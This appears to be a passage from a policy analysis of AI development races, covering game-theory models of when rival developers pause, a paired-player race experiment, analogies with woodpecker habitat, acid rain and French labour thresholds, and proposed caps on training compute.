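With an own gain of 30 per cent a year, a rival's effect of 20 per cent, a discount rate of 15 per cent and a hazard of 40 per cent, the critical delay in detecting a rival's stop is 0.3/0.045, or about 6.7 years. With a longer delay, the firms could race endlessly, though they could also settle on stopping together. With a shorter one, they always stop in the end, but each would like to stop second, so they may go on past the ceiling for a while. When detection is fast, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay, because a firm that holds out gains only the extra progress it makes before its rival's stop becomes known.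 On these numbers, a detection time of months would not by itself cause endless racing.

Distrust does more harm. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be one that never stops, whatever it sees, such as a company whose leaders don't believe in the danger. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational, which here means willing to stop when stopping is in its interest.

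At low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, even if both firms are in fact rational. At intermediate trust, there are two equilibria, one in which both rational firms stop immediately and one in which neither ever stops. At high trust, two rational firms will probably stop. The maximum chance that they race forever falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational, so doubling those odds cuts the maximum to a quarter.

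Faster detection helps a firm that stops first and hopes its rival will follow, because a rational rival responds sooner. But it can undermine an agreement to stop on the same date. Each firm is tempted to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped, and faster detection strengthens that temptation because the firm loses less by waiting. An improvement in detection can therefore make an agreed date unworkable without being large enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

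The table applies the paper's formulas to the same yearly numbers, with trust at 42 per cent.

| Average time to detect a stop | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| 5 years | Either stop at once or never stop |
| 2.5 years | Never stop |
| 1 year | At most a 32% chance of never stopping |
| 3 months | At most a 12% chance of never stopping |

With these numbers, the reversal happens only when trust is between about 38 and 47 per cent. In the paper's own example, where the hazard is twice the gain from progress, the range is roughly 7 to 12 per cent. So the finding is a warning about half-measures in verification, but it applies to a fairly narrow set of cases. In the yearly example, even instant detection doesn't prevent a race to ruin when trust is below about 17 per cent.

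The results depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when development does. If a finished model stays dangerous for as long as it exists, a firm that stops is still exposed, and the level of risk no longer gives it a reason to stop. Its decision then depends on how fast the risk grows, so a severe but constant hazard wouldn't stop the race at all. A higher background risk could even prolong the race, since the firms would have less future profit to protect. The ceiling also no longer holds if a firm that stops may later resume, because a rival's threat to start again can keep both firms developing.

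### Slowing down while safety catches up

A developer that pauses can start again, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, models that choice. A firm at full speed gains 1 unit of capability a year. The safety level, which reflects the state of research and institutions, rises by g units a year, where g is between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the safety level. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard until safety catches up, even during a pause.

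A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate a per unit of capability, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate b, which is smaller. Suppose both firms start exactly at the safety level. If they pace, meaning that they advance at speed g and stay level with safety, their profits grow at g(a − b) a year and there is no danger. With a discount rate of r, each firm's future profits are worth

1 / (r − g(a − b))

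times its current yearly profit. If both race instead, profits grow at a − b, but a disaster may end them. Write h for the effective hazard, the constant rate that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the actual, possibly rising, risk does. Racing is then worth

1 / (r + h − (a − b)).

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, so that r − g(a − b) ≤ r + h − (a − b). The r cancels, which leaves

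h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by pacing. With g = 0.5, a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, it is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent a year.

Five per cent is also the lower of two cut-offs for equilibrium. Below it, firms that start at the safety level can't keep pacing together, because either could do better by racing whatever the other did. The upper cut-off is (1 − g)a, which is 15 per cent here. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race regardless gives up this much growth if it slows to speed g, but it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. Once the hazard exceeds 15 per cent, avoiding it even briefly is worth the lost lead, so unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between 5 and 15 per cent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. At a hazard of 10 per cent and a discount rate of 15 per cent, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit and racing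 6.7, yet a firm that expects its rival to race will race as well.

Faster progress in safety favours restraint because pacing then sacrifices less growth. If g rises to 0.8, the cut-offs fall to 2 and 6 per cent. But the pacing equilibrium doesn't lead to pacing from every starting point. Firms already above the safety level have to pause and live with the danger until safety catches up. In the 10 per cent example, with g at 0.5 and a constant hazard, two evenly matched firms are willing to wait about 3.2 years. If safety would take longer to catch up, they keep racing. So if today's systems are already far ahead of the means to control them, the wait may be too long for firms to choose to pause.

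The firms can also support pacing with a threat. Each paces as long as the other always has, and if either departs, both race forever. When the hazard never exceeds the upper cut-off, this works exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing, so the 5 per cent condition applies again. More elaborate cooperation isn't necessarily safer. For some values, including those in the 10 per cent example, the paper finds an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing beyond the safety level and both expect more profit than from pacing. This exposes everyone else to a disaster that pacing would have avoided.

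This kind of threat works only if rivals find out about a departure. In a further version, an internal model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races during that delay builds a lead that its rival can't undo. Between the two cut-offs, pacing can therefore last only if the delay is no longer than a certain maximum. The values below use the paper's formula for a constant hazard, with the same a, b, g and discount rate.

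| Yearly hazard | Longest delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 8% | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 5.8 years |

Secrecy matters most where the case for pacing is only just strong enough. Below 5 per cent, pacing doesn't last however open the firms are, and above 15 per cent it can survive any delay. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, shorter delays never hurt here, probably because both firms are known to be rational and slowing down is reversible. The paper suggests that outside evaluators embedded in the companies could shorten the delay.

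### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem

Whether rivals could stop voluntarily depends partly on which kind of game they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pause is worthless without enforcement. In a stag hunt, a type of coordination problem, each side wants to match the other, so it will pause once it is confident the other will.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the pessimistic case in 2024, arguing that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently and that "breakout" from any arms-control agreement would be too easy. The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes this argument, along with one from a commentator, Hunter Ash, who contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A country can deter an attack by owning nuclear weapons without firing them, but if building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, a country that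 holds back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

The post itself, whose author teaches philosophy, uses a very simple game to reach a different result. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. A side that builds either wins or, with probability q, loses control of its system and destroys everyone. If the rival pauses, building is the better choice only when (1 − q) times the value of winning is greater than q times the harm of doom. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, pausing is better once q exceeds 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. Ash's figure of 50 per cent corresponds to doom being only as bad as winning is good.

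How bad it is to lose the race doesn't affect this crossover, because a side whose rival pauses can't lose, but it does affect how much trust a pause needs. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9, with q at 12 per cent. Building against a rival that pauses then yields −0.2, so there is no temptation to cheat. But a side that pauses while its rival builds gets −1.96, compared with −1.08 if it builds too. It should therefore build as soon as it thinks the chance that its rival will build is above 19 per cent. If losing is worth −3, that threshold falls to 10 per cent. If losing is worth −1 but q is 30 per cent, the threshold rises to 74 per cent. Aschenbrenner's fear of breakout therefore still applies near the crossover, even though the game there is formally a stag hunt.

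A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputed the payoffs, arguing that superintelligence might give an individual leader a vastly longer life, so winning could be worth much more relative to doom than the post assumes. The author replied that leaders of AI companies may well think this way but government decision-makers mostly don't. The disagreement matters because a ratio of 9 puts the crossover at 10 per cent, while a ratio of 2 puts it at 33 per cent.

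Other writers also reject the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that the usual reasons for racing assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that, on those same assumptions, a race would raise the risk of great-power war and of losing control, so rational states face a problem of trust. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that the situation is clearly an arms race, since going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish participant. Despite its title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reportedly allows for both kinds of game, depending on beliefs about costs and timing.

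The dispute is about the size of the risk more than the logic. In *Racing to Ruin*, developers face a prisoner's dilemma at moderate hazards and a coordination problem at high ones. Two people who agree on the whole analysis can still disagree about which game developers are in, because one thinks the next step carries a 0.1% risk and the other thinks it carries a 10% risk.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

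The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that a ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this reasoning with a model in which two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, or 0 if the winner takes everything. If the winning state raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its system, in which case both states lose C. The paper solves for the value of C at which pausing becomes the better choice.

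The table gives the results for two states when neither is ahead, calculated from the paper's formulas. C is expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe win. "Uncertainty" is the paper's measure of how much luck affects which state succeeds.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
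| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two values, each state wants to do what the other does, as in a stag hunt. A pause is easier when the prize for winning is smaller. It is also easier when there is more uncertainty, because cutting corners then gives a state less of an advantage.

If one state has a lead of 0.2 on the paper's scale, it has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. With a winner's advantage of 1 and uncertainty of 0.1, the leader prefers to pause, whatever the other state does, once C exceeds about 1.4. The state behind keeps racing until C reaches 3.6, because the leader's pause is its best opportunity to overtake. Between those two values, Roussel and colleagues predict that only the leader will stop. The leader's willingness to stop is therefore not enough, and an agreement has to give the state behind something that makes catching up less attractive.

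The model favours a moratorium more than it first appears to. A state that pauses incurs no penalty for delay, faces no risk from its own system and may still win. In effect, the model compares a dangerous race with a perfectly safe one. If a pause delayed the benefits by ten years, or left some danger afterwards, C would have to be higher. The 15 per cent risk is an assumption based on expert surveys, and each state chooses only once. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

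Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' estimate of C is rising, and cite opinion polls, international declarations and new national safety institutes. These all require much less of governments than giving up a technology would. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, their summary for general readers, they accept that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect the benefits of racing to outweigh the costs. They claim that a moratorium isn't necessarily contrary to self-interest, and the model supports that.

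### If one breakthrough ends the game

Critics of a global pause object that rivals usually keep their promises because each could punish the other's breach later. This deterrent would fail if the first state to reach some level of capability gained a self-reinforcing advantage, so that nobody could catch up. A state that reached that level in secret would have no reason to fear punishment, and a threat to race in response would come too late if detecting the breach took longer than securing the advantage.

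Suppose pacing is worth 10, as in the earlier example, and a breakout has an even chance of winning a prize worth 30 or ending in disaster, worth 0. The breakout is then worth 15 on average, and threats about later years don't change that. A rival would hold back only if the chance of disaster were above two thirds.

The objection is strongest against the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that relies on the threat of racing forever. In that model, a firm's lead always brings a finite gain and the rival can always respond, so no step is decisive. The objection has less force against the stag-hunt argument and against Roussel and colleagues. Their games have one round, and pausing can be an equilibrium because a breakout is bad for the side that attempts it. If the danger of losing control is great enough and waiting would reduce it, a state has reason to hold back even when nobody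 could punish it for going ahead.

A breakout may also fail for reasons unrelated to control of the system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticises Aschenbrenner for seeming to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm. In the calculation above, a one-in-three chance that such a war would destroy the prize lowers the breakout's expected payoff from 15 to 10, before counting the harm from the war itself.

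Much depends on the gap between the level at which development stops and the level that would be decisive. If a secret project needed 18 months to cross that gap and rivals could detect it in six, they would have a year to respond, but if it needed only three months, they would find out too late. Nobody knows how long crossing the gap would take, or whether a single decisive level exists.

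## Evidence from race experiments and from announced limits in other fields

In the models so far, firms work out their best choice and make it. Real people may behave differently in a race with money at stake or when they see a legal limit coming.

### A race between paired strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and had each pair compete as two companies developing a technology. The game is related to the model in *To regulate or not*, which Han also co-wrote. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. The participants were 28.5 years old on average, and 44 per cent were South African.

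In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Players also earned a small amount every round, which depended on both choices.

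| Own payoff per round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Choosing Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe raised a player's risk of a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and a player's risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. Someone in the 60 per cent group who chose Unsafe in a third of rounds therefore ran a 20 per cent risk. Only the winner could suffer the setback, unless the race was tied, in which case either player could. The players could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk.

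If both players always chose Safe, each would expect 59 units. If both always chose Unsafe, each would expect 61 in the 10 per cent group, 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group. At the two higher risk levels, both players would therefore do far better by always choosing Safe, but each still had an incentive to choose Unsafe once, because a lead of half a step was enough to win. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice would raise a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99 units even in the 90 per cent group, because it would double the prize and add a risk of only 10 per cent.

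### What made people hurry

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent of the time in each of the others. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the summary table is clear.) The data supported neither of the two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered before collecting them. They had expected participants to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and they had expected people's general taste for risk to affect their choices. They measured this taste by having each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a sure 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70.

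The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two groups. Some of the eight-point difference may therefore come from recruiting different people. The difference is not statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and the influence of paired players on each other.

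The next table converts the results of their fullest regression into percentages, for a participant who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time.

| What changes | Chance of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe last round (participant chose Safe) | 65% |
| Participant is one step behind (both chose Safe last round) | 57% |
| Participant chose Unsafe in round one | 55% |
| Participant picked the next riskier gamble | 49% |
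| Maximum risk is 60% instead of 10% | 47% |
| Maximum risk is 90% instead of 10% | 45% |

The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. Only the effects of the rival's last choice and of being behind are significant at the 5 per cent level. The effect of being behind is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the regression leaves out what participants did in round one. After a round in which the participant chose Unsafe, the sign reverses, and being ahead goes with more haste. A simpler regression that estimates one effect of position for all situations also finds slightly more haste among players who are ahead, though that isn't significant either.

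The response to a rival's last choice is better supported, but still uncertain. The data would look much the same if some pairs played fast throughout for reasons of their own. In the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses significance. They looked for both effects only after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn against treating either as causal. They also note that people copy each other in much the same way in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so the behaviour may have little to do with races.

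The participants were less cautious at high risk than theory predicts. In the paper's model of the game, which has four simple strategies, the only equilibrium at a maximum risk of 90 per cent is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other, so nobody chooses Unsafe. The participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. The models in the previous two sections also predict that firms become careful once the danger is great enough, and this experiment gives some reason to doubt that they reliably would.

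The experiment can't show whether people hurry as a finish approaches, because from round five on, the race was equally likely to end in any round. It tested only the effect of relative position, whereas a developer near a published threshold would also know how far away the threshold was. The prize for winning was also the same in every group, so the experiment couldn't test the two-firm model's prediction that a bigger gap between winning and losing causes a rush. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier tournament experiments in which people often took more risk when a contest was closer to winner-take-all. Those results support the prediction, but the contests didn't involve developing a technology step by step.

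A twenty-minute game for a few pounds also differs greatly from a company's decision about its most valuable product. The largest difference may be that a setback in the game harmed only the player who suffered it, while a catastrophe in an AI race would harm the losing company as well as the winner. The Future of Life Institute funded Han's work on the experiment.

### Cutting trees before the woodpeckers arrive

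Landowners in North Carolina in the 1980s faced a limit with no fixed date, but they could tell how likely it was to reach them. The US Endangered Species Act forbids owners to damage the habitat of a protected species that lives on their land. The red-cockaded woodpecker prefers to nest in pines more than 70 years old. Once a colony had moved in, 1985 federal guidelines required the owner to protect between 60 and 300 acres for it. Owners without woodpeckers could legally cut down all their pines. The birds travel up to 15 miles to find new habitat, so owners could judge their risk by the number of colonies nearby.

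Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, reduce the owner's decision to one comparison. Let γ be the chance that woodpeckers arrive, δ the chance that the authorities notice them, B the income lost if they do, and C the cost of cutting the trees too early. Cutting early pays when

γδB > C.

They cite estimates that one colony costs an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in timber income. If the loss were $100,000, with a 20 per cent chance that a colony would arrive and a 50 per cent chance that it would be detected, an owner would gain by cutting early as long as doing so cost less than $10,000.

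To test this, Lueck and Michael used two government surveys, about five years apart, of 1,199 randomly chosen plots of private forest. They accounted for site quality and the trees' age, species and value. The owner of a 50-year-old stand had a 44.1 per cent chance of cutting it between the surveys if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9 per cent chance if there were 171, the average for plots in the counties with the most woodpeckers. Owners with many colonies nearby also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger than owners with few.

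A few owners probably reacted strongly while most did nothing. Lueck and Michael note that the average harvest age would fall by three years if a tenth of owners cut their trees at 40 years instead of 70. One well-known owner, Ben Cone, lowered his harvest age from 80 years to 40. Lueck and Michael estimate that owners in the southern coastal plain cut between 5,000 and 15,000 acres of suitable pine to avoid the law. That is at most 1.6 per cent of the region's total, though the share was about 5 per cent in the part where woodpeckers were most common.

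The effect isn't statistically significant when Lueck and Michael count only colonies within five miles. They suggest that restrictions may already have stopped owners from cutting on some of those plots. In a separate study, *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, Zhang also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber, and to clear the whole stand when they did.

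Early cutting seems to have faded by the 1990s, when later work by Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of it. By then the government had roughly halved the acreage it expected owners to protect, and from 1995 it offered agreements that exempted owners from further restrictions if they looked after an existing group of birds. If those changes explain the decline, owners stopped cutting early because they had less to lose by waiting. Lueck and Michael also found that the law reduced cutting in the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, where the managers did not own the timber.

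A rush can be far larger when people know a rule is coming but are not yet bound by it. Lueck and Michael mention that after North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times their normal annual amount within a few months. The figure comes from a newspaper report, so it is much weaker evidence than the forest surveys.

These landowners hurried because they could keep whatever they had cut or drained before the rule applied to them, not because they were racing a neighbour. The two-firm model does not include this incentive, but a law on AI could easily create it. The Sanders and Casar bill, for example, would ban new releases above its threshold, so a company with a nearly finished AI model would have a reason to shorten testing and release the model before the pause began, even if it had no rivals.

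### Four years' notice of a cap on sulphur

The US Acid Rain Program came with a longer and more definite warning. It became law on 15 November 1990, and from 1 January 1995 it limited emissions of sulphur dioxide, which comes from burning coal, at 263 of the older and dirtier generating units. Each unit received tradable allowances for a set amount of emissions.

Some economists worry that such a warning increases pollution at first. Mine owners who expect to sell less coal later have a reason to sell more now, which lowers the price and encourages power plants to burn more. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this the green paradox. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, tested for it using coal deliveries to US power plants. They compared plants that would come under the cap in 1995 with plants that already had to meet federal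 emission standards and so had less freedom to react.

The price of coal did fall after the announcement, although cheaper rail transport in those years may explain part of the drop. Di Maria and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in coal burned across all the plants, but plants with more freedom in how they bought coal did burn more. Plants did not switch to high-sulphur coal, which should have been the most tempting to use up before the cap, and some bought cleaner coal instead. In states where regulators had to approve each plant's compliance plan, plants reduced the sulphur content of their fuel before the new law required it.

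Power plants had little room to rush. Most bought their coal under contracts that lasted about ten years on average. They had to produce as much electricity as their customers needed, and coal plants already tended to run close to full capacity. A frontier developer may be in a similar position if its chips are busy day and night. It couldn't do much more computing in the last months before a threshold without taking chips from its customers. It could still move faster by testing less, which has no equivalent in coal consumption.

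Evidence from the plants in states that required approval also suggests that a long warning can be useful. A regulator that reviews each company's plans during the waiting period may get some companies to comply early. But the states compared also differed in other ways, so the approval rule may not have been the cause.

### Staying below 50 employees

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. This threshold is permanent, so the owner of a growing firm can anticipate it years ahead. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012, revised for publication in 2016) covers all French firms between 1995 and 2007. The distribution of firm sizes breaks sharply at exactly 50 employees because some firms that would otherwise have grown past the threshold stay below it.

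The size of the break shows roughly what firms think the rules cost. An owner who wants 53 employees can save money by stopping at 49, while one who wants 200 will accept the rules and keep hiring. If the rules cost more, more firms would stop at 49. Garicano and colleagues estimate from the firm sizes they observed that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. For a firm with 50 employees, that is about the pay of one more person, so even a modest cost can make firms stay below a threshold.

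Employment records don't show how a firm stays at 49 employees. It may have stopped growing, or it may use contractors, split itself in two or report fewer workers than it has. The same doubt applies to a developer that stays just below a threshold.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The table lists the type of halt each case most resembles, how many actors could have influenced each other, and who bore the consequences of any haste.

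| Case | Closest type of halt | Actors | Who bears the harm from haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI race experiment | Common halt | Two | The winner, or either player after a tie |
| Woodpeckers | Lone halt | Many landowners | The birds and the public |
| Wetlands | Individual cap | Many landowners | The public |
| Acid Rain Program | Individual cap | 263 generating units | People who breathe the air |
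| French labour laws | Lone halt, but with duties only | A whole economy | Nobody, since firms hold back |

The experiment is the only case that resembles a common halt, because both players had to stop at the same moment and the leader kept the prize. But a random draw ended that race, so nobody could end it by getting ahead. None of these cases therefore directly tests the two-firm model's prediction that firms facing a common halt will rush to freeze a lead. Fisheries that close to every boat once the total catch reaches a quota might provide a closer test.

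The model fits the evidence better when a halt binds only one party. The woodpecker rules restricted only owners whose land the birds had occupied, while neighbours could go on selling timber. Owners stopped short of the limit by cutting their pines before they were old enough to attract the birds. French firms stopped growing before they reached their threshold, but they could have crossed it and kept growing, so their behaviour is better evidence about thresholds that impose duties, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP, than about thresholds that halt development.

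The model predicts a weak response to individual caps, which fits the Acid Rain Program, but the wetland owners rushed to drain their land under the same type of rule. A likely reason is that drained land stayed drained, while a power plant that burned extra coal in 1994 still had to meet the cap in 1995. A cap on AI would resemble the wetland rule if it exempted existing models, and the Acid Rain Program if it covered them.

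In all the real-world cases, there were too many actors for any one of them to matter much to the others, so a landowner didn't need to guess what a neighbour would do. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers. If they copy each other, as the paired players seem to have done, one company's haste could spread quickly, and so could its restraint if the others could see it.

Landowners who cut early also lost no income if the woodpeckers died out. Developers who believe that their own carelessness could cause a catastrophe that would harm them too have a reason for caution that landowners lacked, so the forest and wetland cases may overstate how much such developers would rush. But far more money is at stake in AI than in a stand of pine, which gives developers a stronger reason to rush.

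The limits in these cases were also fairly easy to check. Governments can count employees and measure emissions. Even rival superpowers found a limit that they could monitor from a distance when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to ban underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons from March 1976. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1976), a US government fact sheet, each country could tell an explosion of that size from an earthquake without the other's help, though that is easier than telling 150 kilotons from 180. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, adds that the idea of a limit arose when new missiles with several warheads had greatly reduced the need for very powerful tests. AI developers, by contrast, badly want the capabilities beyond any likely threshold, and whether a model has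 reached one can depend on who tests it and how hard they try.

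## Limits on training compute

Training compute is the possible basis for a halting threshold that most resembles a count of employees or kilotons. A frontier training run uses thousands of expensive chips for months, and an inspector can count chips and hours without judging how capable the model is. But the same limit affects developers very differently depending on whether their largest models already exceed it, and the capability that a fixed amount of compute can produce rises every year.

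### The proposed levels

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risk of AI escaping human control. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) propose a cap of 10^25 FLOP, as does the Sanders and Casar bill, while Miotti and Wasil (2023) and Aguirre (2025) propose 10^27.

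| Proposal | Date | Cap in FLOP | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | 10^24, with approval needed from 10^22 | Draft treaty |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2025 | 10^25 | Research proposal |
| Sanders and Casar | September 2026 | 10^25, adjusted every year | Bill in committee |
| Miotti and Wasil | 2023 | 10^27 | Policy proposal |
| Aguirre | 2025 | 10^27 | Policy proposal |

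The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They chose a low cap because they think one that is too high would do enormous harm.

They also estimate the training compute of two models that anyone can download. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, from August 2025, took about 5 × 10^24. Both would have exceeded the lowest cap in the table but none of the others.

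Closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, include the leading models of 2026. Their training compute is harder to estimate because the companies often don't publish the necessary figures. The statistician William Fithian told Nautilus his guess that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If 100,000 chips each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, the total would be between 1.0 and 1.6 × 10^27 operations. The chips' real speed could easily differ by a factor of two or three, so this estimate is too rough to show whether Astra is above or below the highest cap. It does suggest that Astra used far more than 10^25 operations.

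### Below the frontier or just above it

The leading companies have almost certainly passed 10^24 and 10^25 already, so they can't race towards a cap at either level. But they would keep the larger models they have already trained. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current AI applications, and the Sanders and Casar bill would ban deployment only of models not yet released. Under a 10^25 cap, a company could therefore go on selling a 10^27 model while a newcomer could train nothing above the cap. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' concern that a slowdown would entrench the frontier companies just as many others are trying to catch up.

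This protection strengthens the incentive to release a nearly finished model before the cap begins, because a company that misses the date could lose years of sales. In the two-firm model, the gap between W and L, the payoffs for arriving first and second, might then be closer to the gap under a common halt than to the small gap under an ordinary individual cap. Legislators could shrink the gap by applying the cap to models already on sale, but customers would then lose services they rely on.

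Suppose the cap is 10^27 operations and neither of two companies has trained anything larger than 3 × 10^26. Each has room for one more large run, about three times the size of its last. With 100,000 chips at 10^15 useful operations a second, that run takes about 116 days. Neither company can shorten it much without more chips, so the one that starts first will probably finish first. The easiest way to start sooner is to spend less time on preparation, such as securing the data centre or planning how to test the model during training.

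Luck plays a small part in a contest like this. If a firm that alone went fast were certain to arrive first, instead of 80 per cent likely, the break-even chance of disaster in the two-firm model would rise from 3 to 5 per cent under an individual cap, and from 13 to 20 per cent under a common halt. All the proposals in the table are individual caps, so the model predicts only a mild rush. The rush would be stronger if the first firm could use its new AI system to speed up its research before the second caught up.

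A cap set close to dangerous levels also leaves less time to catch a developer that secretly breaks it. According to *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, AI models already help researchers build their successors, so each stretch of progress takes less time than the one before. Suppose it takes two years to get from 60 to 80 per cent of the way to a dangerous capability, and one more year to get to 100. A developer that broke a cap set at 60 per cent would need three years to reach the capability, but only one year if the cap were set at 80 per cent.

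If only the United States paused, Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also puts China six to seven months behind, but estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow closely behind American ones. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, for example, and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to follow.

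ChinaTalk adds that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the step before. A company that gives up half its computing power therefore loses much less than half its progress. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs such as compute would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. In the earlier example where only company A halts, company B keeps gaining five points a month. If B's speed depended partly on A's work, B would slow down once it caught up, and A would lose less by stopping.

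### How a fixed cap loosens

Developers keep finding better algorithms and data, which let them reach the same capability with fewer operations. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, puts the reduction at roughly threefold a year on the most demanding benchmarks. If efficiency improves k-fold a year and a cap stays at C, then after t years a developer at the cap can train a model as good as one that would have needed

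C × k^t

operations at the start. This quantity is the cap's effective compute. With a threefold yearly gain, a cap permits nine times as much effective compute after two years. With a sixfold gain it permits 36 times as much. The true rate is uncertain and may differ between capabilities, and the difference compounds.

| Years after the cap begins | Effective compute, threefold gain | Effective compute, sixfold gain |
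|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 6 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 36 times |
| 3 | 27 times | 216 times |
| 5 | 243 times | 7,776 times |

The same arithmetic shows how long a cap would protect companies that already had larger models. A 10^27 model uses a hundred times the compute that a 10^25 cap would allow a newcomer. The newcomer could match that model after 4.2 years at a threefold yearly gain, or 2.6 years at a sixfold gain. Under a 10^24 cap, this would take 6.3 or 3.9 years. After that, the cap would no longer prevent new models from matching the largest ones that existed when it began.

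Efficiency might improve more slowly under a cap, since researchers could no longer test their ideas at full scale. Scher and colleagues don't rely on this slowdown. Their proposed treaty would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Even so, they expect models trained with 10^24 FLOP when the treaty begins to be more capable, perhaps much more capable, than models trained with the same compute in 2025.

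A regulator could instead keep lowering the cap. To hold capability steady against a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a cap of 10^25 would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. The Sanders and Casar bill allows for yearly adjustments, but each cut would give developers a deadline for finishing training runs that exceed the new cap.

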